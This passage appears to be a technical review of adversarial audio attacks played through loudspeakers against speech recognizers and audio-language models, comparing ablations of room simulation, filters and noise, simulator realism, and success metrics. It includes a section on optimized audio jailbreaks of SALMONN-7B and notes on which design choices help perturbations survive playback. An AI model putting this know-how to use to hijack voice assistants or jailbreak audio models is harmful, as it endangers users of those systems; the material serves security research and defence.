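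Sadasivan and colleagues don't report the room or the distance, so the echoes may have been weak. The ten replies also seem to come from one recording. If so, the difference between 70% and 100% is three replies to the same recording and doesn't measure variation between plays.

The attack survived playback, but the iPhone recording withstood much less further distortion than the original file. When Sadasivan and colleagues changed the sampling rate by 20% in either direction, a fairly mild distortion, the file still worked every time but the recording never did. Strong noise reduction lowered the file's success rate to 70% and the recording's to 0%.

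## Which transformations matter most

Protopopov's attack became far less effective when he left out the simulated rooms, but Sadasivan and colleagues' attack worked through a loudspeaker without any. They had designed their attacks to withstand different kinds of playback distortion. In *AS2T*, an attack on speaker recognition systems, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) divide this distortion into reverberation, ambient noise and equipment distortion. Shifted frame boundaries are a fourth kind. In an ablation, researchers recompute an attack without one of the simulated distortions and measure how much worse it performs.

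### The ablations side by side

The table covers only tests with a real loudspeaker. It leaves out Qin and colleagues, who tested in simulated rooms, and Ettenhofer and colleagues, whose main attack failed in the office with or without RIRs.

| Distortion removed | Attack and model | Outcome measure | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured RIRs | Yakura and Sakuma, 2018, DeepSpeech | SNR of a working file (Bach; Owl City) | 9.3 to −4.2 dB; 11.8 to −3.8 dB |
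| Filter, or noise | Yakura and Sakuma, 2018, DeepSpeech | Same | No working file in either case |
| Simulated rooms | Protopopov, 2026, Wav2Vec 2.0 | Phoneme error rate (masked; unmasked) | 3% to 91%; 13% to 94% |
| Time shifts | Protopopov, 2026, Wav2Vec 2.0 | Same | 3% to 10%; 13% to 55% |
| Filter | Protopopov, 2026, Wav2Vec 2.0 | Same | 3% to 6%; 13% to 20% |
| Time shifts | Dörr and colleagues, 2020, DeepSpeech | Average edit distance, four files | 22.7 to 28.2 |
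| RIRs | Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025, Qwen-Audio | Cases with a success in ten trials, loudspeakers on opposite sides | 100% to 0% |
| Deleted frequency bands | Sadasivan and colleagues, 2025, Qwen2-Audio | Successful replies out of ten | 100% to 0% |
| Noise | Sadasivan and colleagues, 2025, Qwen2-Audio | Same | 100% to 70% |

The measures differ too much to put the transformations in a single ranking, and in most rows, loudness or computing time changed along with the distortion. Dörr and colleagues avoided part of this problem by setting the same loudness limit for the versions with and without time shifts, so a louder perturbation is unlikely to explain their gain.

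*GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026), the most recent of these attacks, has no ablation of its distortions. The attacker plays a short precomputed sound just before someone speaks to Whisper or Omnilingual ASR, two current open recognizers. Liu et al. optimized the sound over random silence, 271 measured RIRs, random filters and noise, and about 90% of their over-the-air trials succeeded. In the indoor tests, the loudspeaker was only 10 to 20 cm from the recording laptop. The direct sound is 8 to 14 dB stronger at that range than at 0.5 m, so the attack might have worked there with much less preparation for echoes.

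### The conflict over rooms

Two rows of the table seem to conflict. In 2018, a filter and noise were enough to make DeepSpeech transcribe "hello world" without any RIRs, but in 2026, removing the simulated rooms weakened the attack on Wav2Vec 2.0 far more than removing any other transformation.

However, Protopopov never added noise. His version without room impulse responses used only the filter and time shifts, so the closest 2018 version is the one with the filter alone, which also failed. The results don't contradict each other, because neither experiment tested the other's combination.

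The two experiments also measured different things. Yakura and Sakuma looked for a file that worked and reported its SNR, so their result shows how much louder the perturbation had to be without RIRs. Protopopov reported the error rate of the file his procedure produced. Without rooms or noise, that procedure did not make the perturbation any louder once it worked when fed directly to the recognizer. If Yakura and Sakuma had removed the RIRs and kept the SNR at 9.3 dB, their Bach file would presumably have failed too, since it needed −4.2 dB. So leaving out RIRs can do the most damage when nothing else changes, even if a much louder perturbation can make up for it.

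Yuan and colleagues' *CommanderSong* (2018) supports the idea that a louder perturbation can compensate for leaving room effects out of the optimization. To prepare songs for playback to Kaldi, they added random noise during optimization instead of using RIRs. For the two commands they tested over the air, the SNR was 15.8 and 14.8 dB in the versions given to Kaldi as files, but 1.7 and 1.3 dB in the versions made for playback. Relative to the music, the playback perturbations therefore had about 26 and 22 times as much power as those in the files.

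That test is also relevant to distance, because the 2018 result on DeepSpeech came from only 0.5 m, where echoes are weak and RIRs are easier to replace. *CommanderSong* worked at 1.5 m in a meeting room of 16 by 8 by 4 m. If the room's T60 was between 0.6 and 0.8 seconds, the usual textbook formula gives a distance of roughly 1.4 to 1.7 m at which the echoes are as strong as the direct sound. Noise without RIRs can therefore work against Kaldi even when the echoes are about as strong as the direct sound.

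The published success rates of 60% to 96% overstate how well it worked, though, because they seem to count correct words instead of complete commands. If 90% of words were correct and errors were independent, a ten-word command would come through intact only about 35% of the time. None of these experiments tested noise in place of RIRs at distances of 3 m or more, where Imperio and Metamorph had to work.

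### What noise does to the optimization

By the second-order expansion given earlier, averaging over weak white noise of variance $\sigma^2$ adds about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

to the loss, where $H$ is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives and the trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of its diagonal entries. Suppose one perturbation has a loss of 0.01 and a noise term of 0.20, while another has a loss of 0.05 and a noise term of 0.02. Without noise the optimizer prefers the first. With noise the totals are 0.21 and 0.07, so it prefers the second, which lies in a flatter region and tolerates more disturbance.

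Echoes also disturb the signal, but in a different way. Scale the RIR so that the direct sound has strength 1, and call the rest of it $r$. The disturbance is then

$$e=(x+\delta)*r$$

Reverberation comes from the audio file itself, so it gets stronger and weaker with the signal. Turning up the loudspeaker helps against air conditioner noise but leaves the echoes just as strong relative to the direct sound. Making the perturbation louder than the music helps against the music's echoes, but the perturbation's own echoes grow with it. At 3 m in the lab where Imperio was tested, the echoes were stronger than the direct sound, so making the loudspeaker or the perturbation louder could solve only part of the problem.

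The disturbance also follows the signal's spectrum. In the earlier example, the single echo at half amplitude is 6 dB below the direct sound at every frequency. White noise that is 20 dB below the signal on average, which is at the stronger end of the range Liu and colleagues used, is 40 dB below it at frequencies where the signal is 20 dB stronger than average. At those frequencies, training with noise prepares the perturbation for far less disturbance than the echo causes. Where the signal is 20 dB weaker than average, the noise is as strong as the signal, so training prepares the perturbation for more disturbance than the echo would cause.

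Noise is also wasteful because it requires the perturbation to withstand changes that echoes can't produce. Because convolution is linear in $r$, the echoes of a given file can vary in at most as many independent ways as $r$ has samples. A 0.4-second RIR has 6,400 samples, while a four-second clip has 64,000. White noise varies in all 64,000 directions, at least ten times as many as the echoes can. This is consistent with the much louder perturbations that both 2018 attacks needed when they relied on noise.

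The expansion is reliable only for small disturbances, and an echo at half the amplitude of the direct sound is too large. The practical way to find out how the loss will respond to reverberation is to apply actual RIRs and average the results.

### Two uses of a filter

The filter looks essential in the 2018 results and nearly useless in the 2026 ones, but the two filters had different jobs. Write $B$ for a band-pass filter. Yakura and Sakuma filtered only the perturbation, while Protopopov filtered everything that passes through the equipment:

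$$f\big((x+B(\delta))*h\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad f\big(B((x+\delta)*h)\big)=f\big((B(x)+B(\delta))*h\big)$$

The second expression merges the two filters into one. The perturbation passes through $B$ in both versions, so they differ only in that the second also filters the recording.

When a filter applies only to the perturbation, the attacker chooses the band, which can be as narrow as the 1,000 to 4,000 Hz used in 2018 without misrepresenting how the equipment changes the music.

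Filtering the whole signal assumes that the equipment removes the same frequencies, and the attack suffers if that assumption is wrong. If Yakura and Sakuma had applied their narrow filter to the music as well, the optimizer would have received music with nothing below 1,000 Hz. A real loudspeaker would have played much of the missing sound, and the perturbation would not have compensated for it. Protopopov's filter avoids this error because it passes nearly everything, which also explains why removing it made so little difference. His ablation therefore doesn't test whether restricting the perturbation to a narrow band is useful.

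Liu and colleagues draw a random filter at each step, with a lower cutoff between 1 and 1,000 Hz and an upper cutoff between 4,000 and 8,000 Hz. Every such filter passes the range from 1,000 to 4,000 Hz, which is the band Yakura and Sakuma had chosen. Sound at 500 Hz or 6,000 Hz gets through about half the time. Averaging over the filters therefore favors the middle band but still allows other frequencies. Liu and colleagues write that random cutoffs improve robustness across devices, but they report no comparison with fixed cutoffs.

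A band-pass filter is still a crude model of equipment because it omits the uneven frequency response within the band that the Metamorph measurements found. Measured RIRs include this unevenness, so the 2018 attack accounted for some equipment effects even without its filter, whereas the simulated RIRs of 2026 included no equipment effects.

Like Metamorph, *CommanderSong* gives a reason to doubt that physical devices make the filter essential. It used no filter, yet Kaldi correctly recognized 90% and 96% of the attacker's words when they were played through a JBL Clip 2, the same portable loudspeaker that Yakura and Sakuma used. The loudspeaker's limits therefore can't fully explain why Yakura and Sakuma needed the filter. DeepSpeech may be harder to attack in this way, or the versions without a filter may have needed a louder perturbation than they tried.

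### Errors without a target

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) describes a different kind of attack, which survived playback with no simulated room, filter or noise. A neural network called WavLM first turns the speech into a sequence of features that describe how it sounds. The optimizer slightly changes these features instead of adding a perturbation to the sound. A vocoder, another neural network, then generates speech from the changed features. Over 50 steps, the optimizer tries to make the correct text as unlikely as possible for Whisper-small. It also penalizes jitter in the features and energy above 6,000 Hz, but only to keep the speech sounding natural.

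Liao and colleagues tested playback indoors with a loudspeaker and smartphones, using 100 English utterances from three speakers. They measured WER against what the speaker said, so a high WER means the attack worked. The WER was 78.23% for the altered speech and 7.45% for the original speech played in the same way.

The clean recordings rule out playback alone as the cause. Liao and colleagues don't report a further control, which would be to play speech through a loudspeaker after it has gone through WavLM and the vocoder without an attack. On files, such speech had a WER of only 6.6%, so the vocoder is probably not the cause. They also don't report the recognizer, the distance or the room size, and they call the experiment preliminary.

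The altered speech seems to depend little on the fine detail of the waveform. In tests on audio files with Whisper-small, a low-pass filter lowered the WER from 75.43% to 68.39% for the altered speech, and from 61.06% to 16.28% for a standard attack that adds a perturbation to the waveform. An attack that still works after filtering is more likely to work when played through a loudspeaker.

Much of an attack's robustness to playback depends on whether it is targeted. A targeted attack fails as soon as playback changes the audio enough that it is no longer transcribed as the target text. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong transcription, and a random change to audio that is already transcribed wrongly usually produces another wrong transcription.

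A simple model shows how large the difference is. Suppose playback spoils each word of the output independently with probability $q$. A targeted attack on $n$ words that always works as a file then succeeds with probability $(1-q)^n$. For an untargeted attack that already gets a share $w$ of the words wrong, wrong words stay wrong and some of the right ones become wrong, so the new share is

$$w'=w+(1-w)\,q$$

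With $q=7.45\%$, the WER of clean playback, a ten-word targeted attack would produce its exact text only 46% of the time. The untargeted attack would go from 75.43% to about 77%. This is close to the measured 78.23%, although the two figures come from different recordings and possibly different recognizers. The model also tends to overestimate the targeted attack's success, since adversarial words are usually more fragile than ordinary speech.

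### Playback in "I am bad"

Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025), in *I am bad*, studied jailbreaks, inputs that make a model give replies its training should prevent. They optimized sounds to make SALMONN-7B, an audio-language model, more likely to produce a set of 66 derogatory sentences, and did not model playback during optimization. They then tested each sound with written requests that the model normally refuses, and another language model judged whether the replies were harmful. Any harmful reply counted as a success, so this goal too is much looser than producing one fixed transcription.

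They then degraded nine of the sounds in four ways:

| Treatment | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 30.0% |
| Band-pass filter | 31.5% |
| Short silences | 22.8% |
| Noise removal | 20.6% |
| Playback, recorded by an iPhone 12 | 12.8% |

Playback removed nearly four fifths of the jailbreak sounds' effect, if the right baseline is the 8% success rate of unoptimized random noise given to the model as a file. The sounds' advantage over that baseline fell from 22 points to 4.8. The success rate of the most successful sound, which had a very tight limit on its perturbation, fell from 56.7% to 13.4%. Gupta and colleagues still write that many of the jailbreaks kept a considerable success rate after recording.

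The band-pass result suggests that losing very high and low frequencies did not cause this drop, although the paper doesn't give the filter's range. Echoes, uneven equipment, background noise and shifted frames remain possible causes. It's also unclear how strong the echoes were, because the paper gives the distance to the loudspeaker as "4s", apparently a typo.

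## How well simulated rooms stand in for real ones

Playback changes a sound in several ways that the basic image-source method doesn't model. The method treats a room as an empty box with flat walls that absorb every frequency equally, and assumes the loudspeaker sends sound equally in all directions. Newer simulators can remedy most of these simplifications, but one affects every method that represents playback as convolution with an RIR.

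### What the mirror images leave out

A flat wall reflects sound in one direction, while bookshelves and rough plaster also scatter it in others. Bezzam, Scheibler and colleagues (2020), in *A Study on More Realistic Room Simulation for Far-Field Keyword Spotting*, split the reflected energy into two parts. If a surface absorbs a share $\alpha$ of the incoming energy $E$ and scatters a share $s$ of the rest, then

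$$E_{\text{mirror}}=E(1-\alpha)(1-s),\qquad E_{\text{scattered}}=E(1-\alpha)\,s$$

The image-source method sets the scattering coefficient $s$ to zero, so it models only mirror-like reflections. With $s=0.3$, only $0.7^5\approx17\%$ of the energy that survives five reflections has been reflected this way every time. The late tail of a real RIR therefore consists mostly of sound that the method doesn't model.

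Sound also bends around obstacles, especially at low frequencies. *A round robin on room acoustical simulation and auralization* (Brinkmann, Aspöck and colleagues, 2019) compared simulation programs with measurements. Below about 300 Hz, most of the sound energy went around a panel one metre square. Only one program reproduced this, while the others calculated a strong echo that wasn't there. All were largely right above 600 Hz. When a partition blocked the direct path, only two simulations included the sound that came around it, and they differed by more than 10 dB at 100 Hz. Imperio's simulated rooms had no obstacles, so the attack wasn't optimized for situations such as a loudspeaker under a table.

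Absorption varies with frequency. Suppose a room has a T60 of 0.8 seconds at 250 Hz and 0.4 seconds at 4,000 Hz, and the simulator uses 0.6 seconds for both. After 0.2 seconds, the real sound has fallen by 15 dB at 250 Hz and 30 dB at 4,000 Hz, but the simulated sound has fallen by 20 dB at both. The simulated tail therefore has too little bass and too much treble.

A loudspeaker that faces the microphone has a similar effect, because it sends high frequencies mostly forward and low frequencies in all directions. A simulator that ignores this makes the high-frequency echoes too strong relative to the direct sound. *On the relevance of acoustic measurements for creating realistic virtual acoustic environments* (2023) reports that the source's directional pattern is very important for reproducing a real room. In *Realistic sources, receivers and walls improve the generalisability* (2022), adding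 measured directional patterns and more realistic walls to simulated training data reduced errors in estimating the geometry of real rooms by over 70%.

The remaining omission concerns convolution itself. As *Realistic multi-microphone data simulation for distant speech recognition* (2017) notes, an impulse response describes everything that happens to a sound only if the system is linear and doesn't change over time. An overdriven loudspeaker isn't linear. If it adds a small squared term to its input $x+\delta$, the output is

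$$(x+\delta)+c(x+\delta)^2=x+\delta+c\,x^2+2c\,x\delta+c\,\delta^2$$

The term $2c\,x\delta$ multiplies the recording by the perturbation. If the recording contains a 1,000 Hz tone and the perturbation contains a 1,500 Hz tone, this term adds tones at 500 and 2,500 Hz. Convolution can only strengthen, weaken or delay frequencies already present, so no RIR, measured or simulated, can produce the new tones. The clipping in Szurley and Kolter's recordings is an extreme case of the same problem.

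A fixed room impulse response (RIR) represents a talker who stays still. In *FFASR*, a test of speech recognizers in simulated rooms, Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026) replaced fixed RIRs with ones that changed as the talker moved. This raised the average word error rate of 15 leading recognizers by 1.3 to 2.7 percentage points, depending on the noise level.

### What newer simulators add

| Simulator | Scattering | Bending around obstacles | Absorption by frequency | Directional loudspeaker | Nonlinear distortion |
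|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic image-source method | No | No | No | No | No |
| Pyroomacoustics with ray tracing | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, in recent versions | No |
| Wave-based solver | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hybrid used for *FFASR* | Yes | Below 2,000 Hz | Yes | Yes | No |

Ray tracing sends out thousands of rays, follows them as they bounce and scatter, and records how much energy reaches the microphone at each moment. The simulator then generates random pulses whose energy follows this curve. The resulting impulse response can have a realistic decay, but the timing of its late echoes is random.

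A wave-based solver instead divides the room into small cells and uses wave physics to calculate the sound pressure in each, so the result includes bending and interference. The computation grows steeply with frequency, so Saini and colleagues used a wave-based solver only below 2,000 Hz and a ray-based method above that. They also imitated a small device's microphone by filtering out sound below 70 Hz and adding some noise, but neither step introduces nonlinear distortion.

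Other work makes simulation faster without making it more realistic. *PathRIR* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses one neural network to skip unimportant reflections and another to predict the energy of the missing tail. With up to ten reflections per path, it ran 279 times as fast as Pyroomacoustics, the reference simulator. Its reverberation times were within 37 milliseconds of the reference values on average, but the squared error of the waveform was about 27% of the reference's energy. An RIR can therefore have nearly the right reverberation time while its individual echoes differ considerably. Because the reference RIRs were also simulated, the test doesn't show how well either program matches a real room.

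### Comparisons with measured rooms

Brinkmann and colleagues gave six teams the geometry and estimated absorption of three real rooms, but not the measured RIRs, and the teams simulated the rooms using five programs in total. On average, the simulated reverberation times were 58% too long around 125 Hz and 35% too long around 250 Hz. Between 500 and 2,000 Hz the errors had no consistent direction, but most were large enough for a listener to notice. The simulations agreed better with a textbook formula based on the same absorption data than with the measurements, so inaccurate absorption data probably caused much of the error.

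*Comparing Open-Source Room Acoustics Simulation Tools* (Dijkman, Hoekstra and Hornikx, 2025) tested four programs on a room from a public database. None stayed within the just-noticeable difference for reverberation time at all frequencies, even though the database supplied absorption values already fitted to the room's measured reverberation time. I-Simpa, a ray-based program, came closest, and Pyroomacoustics deviated more. The wave-based program overestimated low-frequency reverberation, perhaps because the researchers had to approximate how the surfaces respond to sound waves. A more complete physical model needs more information about the room, and errors in that information can cancel its advantage.

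Götz, Nielsen and colleagues (2025), in *Room-acoustic simulations as an alternative to measurements for audio-algorithm evaluation*, got better results from a wave-based solver. They simulated 72 measured RIRs from two rooms and ran three audio algorithms on both the measured and simulated versions. For a neural network that removes echoes from speech, the correlation between output quality on each simulated RIR and on its measured counterpart was 0.92 with the wave-based solver, 0.68 with a ray-based program from the same company and 0.28 with ray tracing in Pyroomacoustics. The Pyroomacoustics simulation therefore gave little indication of which real positions would be difficult.

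All four authors work for the company that sells the wave-based solver. The simulations also differed in several ways. The Pyroomacoustics version used a generic directional pattern for the loudspeaker, while the company's programs used a model of the actual one, so the low correlation can't be attributed to ray tracing alone.

For speech recognition, Saini and colleagues compared 44 measured RIRs from one office with simulated versions of them. The office had three acoustic treatments, with reverberation times from about 0.3 to 0.9 seconds. The 15 leading recognizers averaged a WER of 29.0% with measured RIRs and 27.7% with simulated ones. The researchers describe this result as specific to that site. Most of them work for the same simulator company as Götz and colleagues. Both versions convolved clean speech with an RIR, so neither included loudspeaker distortion.

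The effect on training can be much larger. Bezzam and colleagues trained detectors for the wake phrase "Hey Snips" with simulated copies of a measured RIR collection, then tested them on speech played from 3 m away in a real office. They compared how often each detector missed the phrase with the rate for training on the measured RIRs:

| Simulation used in training | Change in missed phrases |
|---|---|
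| Image-source method, one absorption value | +55.1% |
| Same, with absorption by air | +16.7% |
| Same, with wall materials instead of one absorption value | −0.8% |
| Image sources and ray tracing, one absorption value | +10.4% |
| Same, with absorption by air | +5.0% |
| Same, with wall materials instead of one absorption value | +40.3% |

Adding wall materials greatly improved the basic method but made the more complete one worse. Bezzam and colleagues took the absorption values from a general table of materials and estimated scattering from the amount of furniture, so both inputs may have been wrong. The image-source version with wall materials did as well as the measured RIRs in this test, even though it modeled neither scattering nor furniture. Good performance on one task therefore doesn't show that a simulation is physically accurate.

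A generator can also learn directly from measured RIRs. *Efficient learning-based sound propagation for virtual and real-world audio processing applications* (2024) used such a network, IR-GAN, to make training data for a speech recognizer. The recognizer's error rate on speech with real RIRs was 8.95% lower than when it was trained on data from a geometric simulator, but a version of IR-GAN without constraints on its output did poorly.

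### Why an attack needs more accuracy than training does

An attacker who averages over many simulated rooms doesn't need any of them to match a real room exactly. If the simulator makes one room's reverberation 35% too long, another randomly drawn room may have the right length. Errors that every simulated room shares matter most.

Let $c$ be such an error, so that the real response is $h+c$ whenever the simulator generates $h$. To first order, the real loss differs from the simulated one by

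$$\Delta\ell\;\approx\;\sum_n g(n)\,\big((x+\delta)*c\big)(n)$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss at the microphone. Drawing more rooms improves the average over $h$ but leaves $c$ in place.

Errors in a room simulator can affect an adversarial attack more than they affect a speech recognizer trained on the same simulator. Training fits one network to thousands of different recordings, and the speech it must then recognize hasn't been adapted to the simulator. An attacker instead adjusts tens of thousands of audio samples in a single recording to suit one network and one simulator, so the optimizer can exploit details of the simulation that don't exist in a real room.

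The attack also has less margin for error. Suppose simulation errors change each word's score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, and the recognizer gets a word wrong when the score falls by more than that word's margin. With a margin of 2.5, the recognizer gets each word right 99.4% of the time and a whole ten-word sentence right 94% of the time. With the same simulation errors but a margin of 0.5, those figures fall to 69% and 2.5%.

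Saini and colleagues saw a milder version of this with ordinary speech. For robust recognizers, word error rates with measured and simulated room impulse responses were usually within about one percentage point of each other, but for fragile ones the difference reached 12.7 points. An optimized perturbation that only just produces its target is likely to be even more fragile.

### Learning playback from paired recordings

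One alternative is to learn all the changes that playback and recording make to a sound from real recordings. The neural replay simulator of Wang and colleagues takes a sound file and predicts what a microphone would record. They trained it on pairs of original and replayed speech, about 12.5 hours from 103 people. A label sets which combination of loudspeaker and phone the network imitates. Because the network isn't restricted to convolution, it can in principle learn distortion that no RIR can represent. Its training loss compares the strength of each frequency at several time scales but not the phase, so the network may reproduce the timing of fine details less accurately.

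An attack on speaker verification only has to push a similarity score between two recordings over a threshold, which is a looser goal than producing an exact sentence. Wang and colleagues tested attacks with and without the simulator on two verification models, RawNet, which learns its features from raw samples, and ECAPA, which uses the mel-frequency cepstrum:

| Model attacked | Models used to compute the attack | Success after playback, without simulator | With simulator |
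|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet | RawNet | 33.5% | 66.9% |
| RawNet | Three other models | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| ECAPA | ECAPA | 100% | 100% |
| ECAPA | Three other models | 57.8% | 75.8% |

The four gains average 13.2 percentage points instead of the published 17.8. The published average probably excludes the attack that already worked every time, since the other three gains average 17.6.

Some of the gain may come from longer optimization. In the published pseudocode, the gradient doesn't pass through the replay simulator, which is used to produce the starting audio and to check whether the attack can stop. With the simulator, optimization continues until the attack works on the predicted recording, rather than stopping as soon as it works on the file itself. The 20-step limit is just enough for a sample to reach the maximum allowed change, so the extra steps can also make the perturbation louder.

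The results without the simulator support this explanation. Attacks computed on ECAPA alone fooled RawNet in about 59% of replays, while attacks computed on RawNet itself fooled it in only 33.5%. This would be surprising if the RawNet attacks had used all the steps and loudness they were allowed. A direct attack that always runs for 20 steps would separate the two effects, but Wang and colleagues don't report one.

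All the recordings were made in one soundproof studio, with the phone 0.3 m from the loudspeaker. The results cover nine combinations of equipment, but the simulator was apparently trained with the same equipment. The simulator might imitate a loudspeaker well and still fail in an office with strong echoes.

The same paper proposes a detector for these attacks. It learns the distribution of genuine speech in the internal features of Wav2Vec 2.0 and flags recordings that lie too far from it, so it needs no examples of attacks for training. Its equal error rate, the error rate when it misses attacks and flags genuine speech at the same rate, was 11.2%, compared with 19.8% for an earlier method that checks how much the verification score changes after a vocoder regenerates the speech.

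The detector wrongly flagged 2.6% of genuine audiobook recordings but 19.9% of genuine recordings from online videos. Wang and colleagues don't give a separate result for attacks made with the replay simulator. About 93% of the recordings in their attack dataset had been played through a loudspeaker and recorded on a phone, while the genuine speech came straight from existing collections. The detector may therefore have partly learned to recognize playback. Testing it on unaltered speech replayed in the same studio would show how much of its accuracy depends on the perturbations.

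### Exact transcriptions in real rooms

The main playback tests in ordinary rooms that counted exact transcriptions differ in how much the test room influenced the attack:

| Attack and recognizer | Source of RIRs | Did the room influence tuning or selection? | Examples and plays | Exact transcriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yakura and Sakuma, 2018, DeepSpeech | Measured | Yes, they chose each file by playing it there | 6 files, 10 loudspeaker plays each | 100% of plays |
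| Chen and colleagues, 2020, DeepSpeech | Measured | Unclear, they set weights by playback in an unnamed room | 20 files, 100 plays each per position | 100% of plays at 3 m, 50% at 8 m |
| Schönherr and colleagues, 2020, Kaldi, clear path | Simulated | No | 20 examples in each of 3 rooms, 5 plays each | 4 of 60 |
| Same, blocked path | Simulated | No | Same | 1 of 60 |
| Ettenhofer and colleagues, 2023, SpeechBrain | Generated by a network | No | About 143 files, 10 plays each | 0% of plays |
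| Same, narrower T60 range | Generated by a network | Yes, they chose the range by playback there | 50 files, 10 plays each | 8.4% of plays |
| Protopopov, 2026, Wav2Vec 2.0, best version | Simulated | Not reported | 1 file, 10 plays | 40% of plays |

For Schönherr and colleagues, the last column apparently counts examples that worked at least once when played. Their 20 examples include some that they couldn't play because of clipping.

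Only three rows, covering four rooms in total, describe rooms that clearly had no influence on the attack. A few examples worked in three of these rooms, but none of the 143 files worked in the fourth, an office. If those files were independent, the true share of working files there would be below about 2%. Schönherr and colleagues had a higher success rate, 4 of 60, but they also used a different recognizer and different equipment.

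The two rows from Ettenhofer and colleagues offer the most direct comparison because the office, equipment and recognizer stayed the same. The rise from zero to 8.4% shows how much access to the room helped for one attack and one sentence.

In the table, the attacks with measured RIRs had higher success rates than those with simulated ones, but both targeted DeepSpeech, while all the attacks with simulated or generated RIRs targeted other recognizers. The higher success rates could come from the RIRs, from a weakness in DeepSpeech or from the short target phrases. Separating these explanations would require computing the same attack on one recognizer, once with measured RIRs and once with simulated ones, and playing the results in the same unseen rooms.

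### Three ways to count success

The last column mixes two kinds of count, and the average WER is a third. Suppose that file $i$ out of $N$ works in a share $p_i$ of its plays. Then

$$\bar p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad P_i(k)=1-(1-p_i)^k$$

Here $\bar p$ is the chance that a randomly chosen file works on a single play, which matters to an attacker who has one attempt and cannot test the files. An attacker who can keep trying cares more about $P_i(k)$, the chance that file $i$ works at least once in $k$ independent plays.

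Ettenhofer and colleagues' office test with the narrower T60 range shows how far these numbers can differ. The average success rate per play was 8.4%, but an attacker who could find the two files that always worked would have had a 100% success rate. The other 48 files shared 22 successes, with at most nine each, so between 3 and 22 of them worked at least once. Including the two that always worked, between 5 and 24 of the 50 files worked at least once, a rate of 10% to 48%.

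One perfect transcription proves that an attack is possible under those conditions, but it is weak evidence of how often other files will work, especially if the researchers tried many candidates.

Average WER measures how far the transcriptions were from the target. In Imperio's lab, at a T60 of 0.42 seconds, masking raised the average WER for the version with the longest RIRs from 33.3% to 69.6%, but the masked and unmasked attacks each produced 2 perfect transcriptions from 20 examples.

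The average WER can also exceed 100%, because a recognizer may insert more words than the reference contains. In Saini and colleagues' noisiest recordings, the smallest version of Whisper reached 137% by repeating phrases and inventing sentences. A few outputs like these could considerably raise an attack's average WER without changing the number of exact matches.
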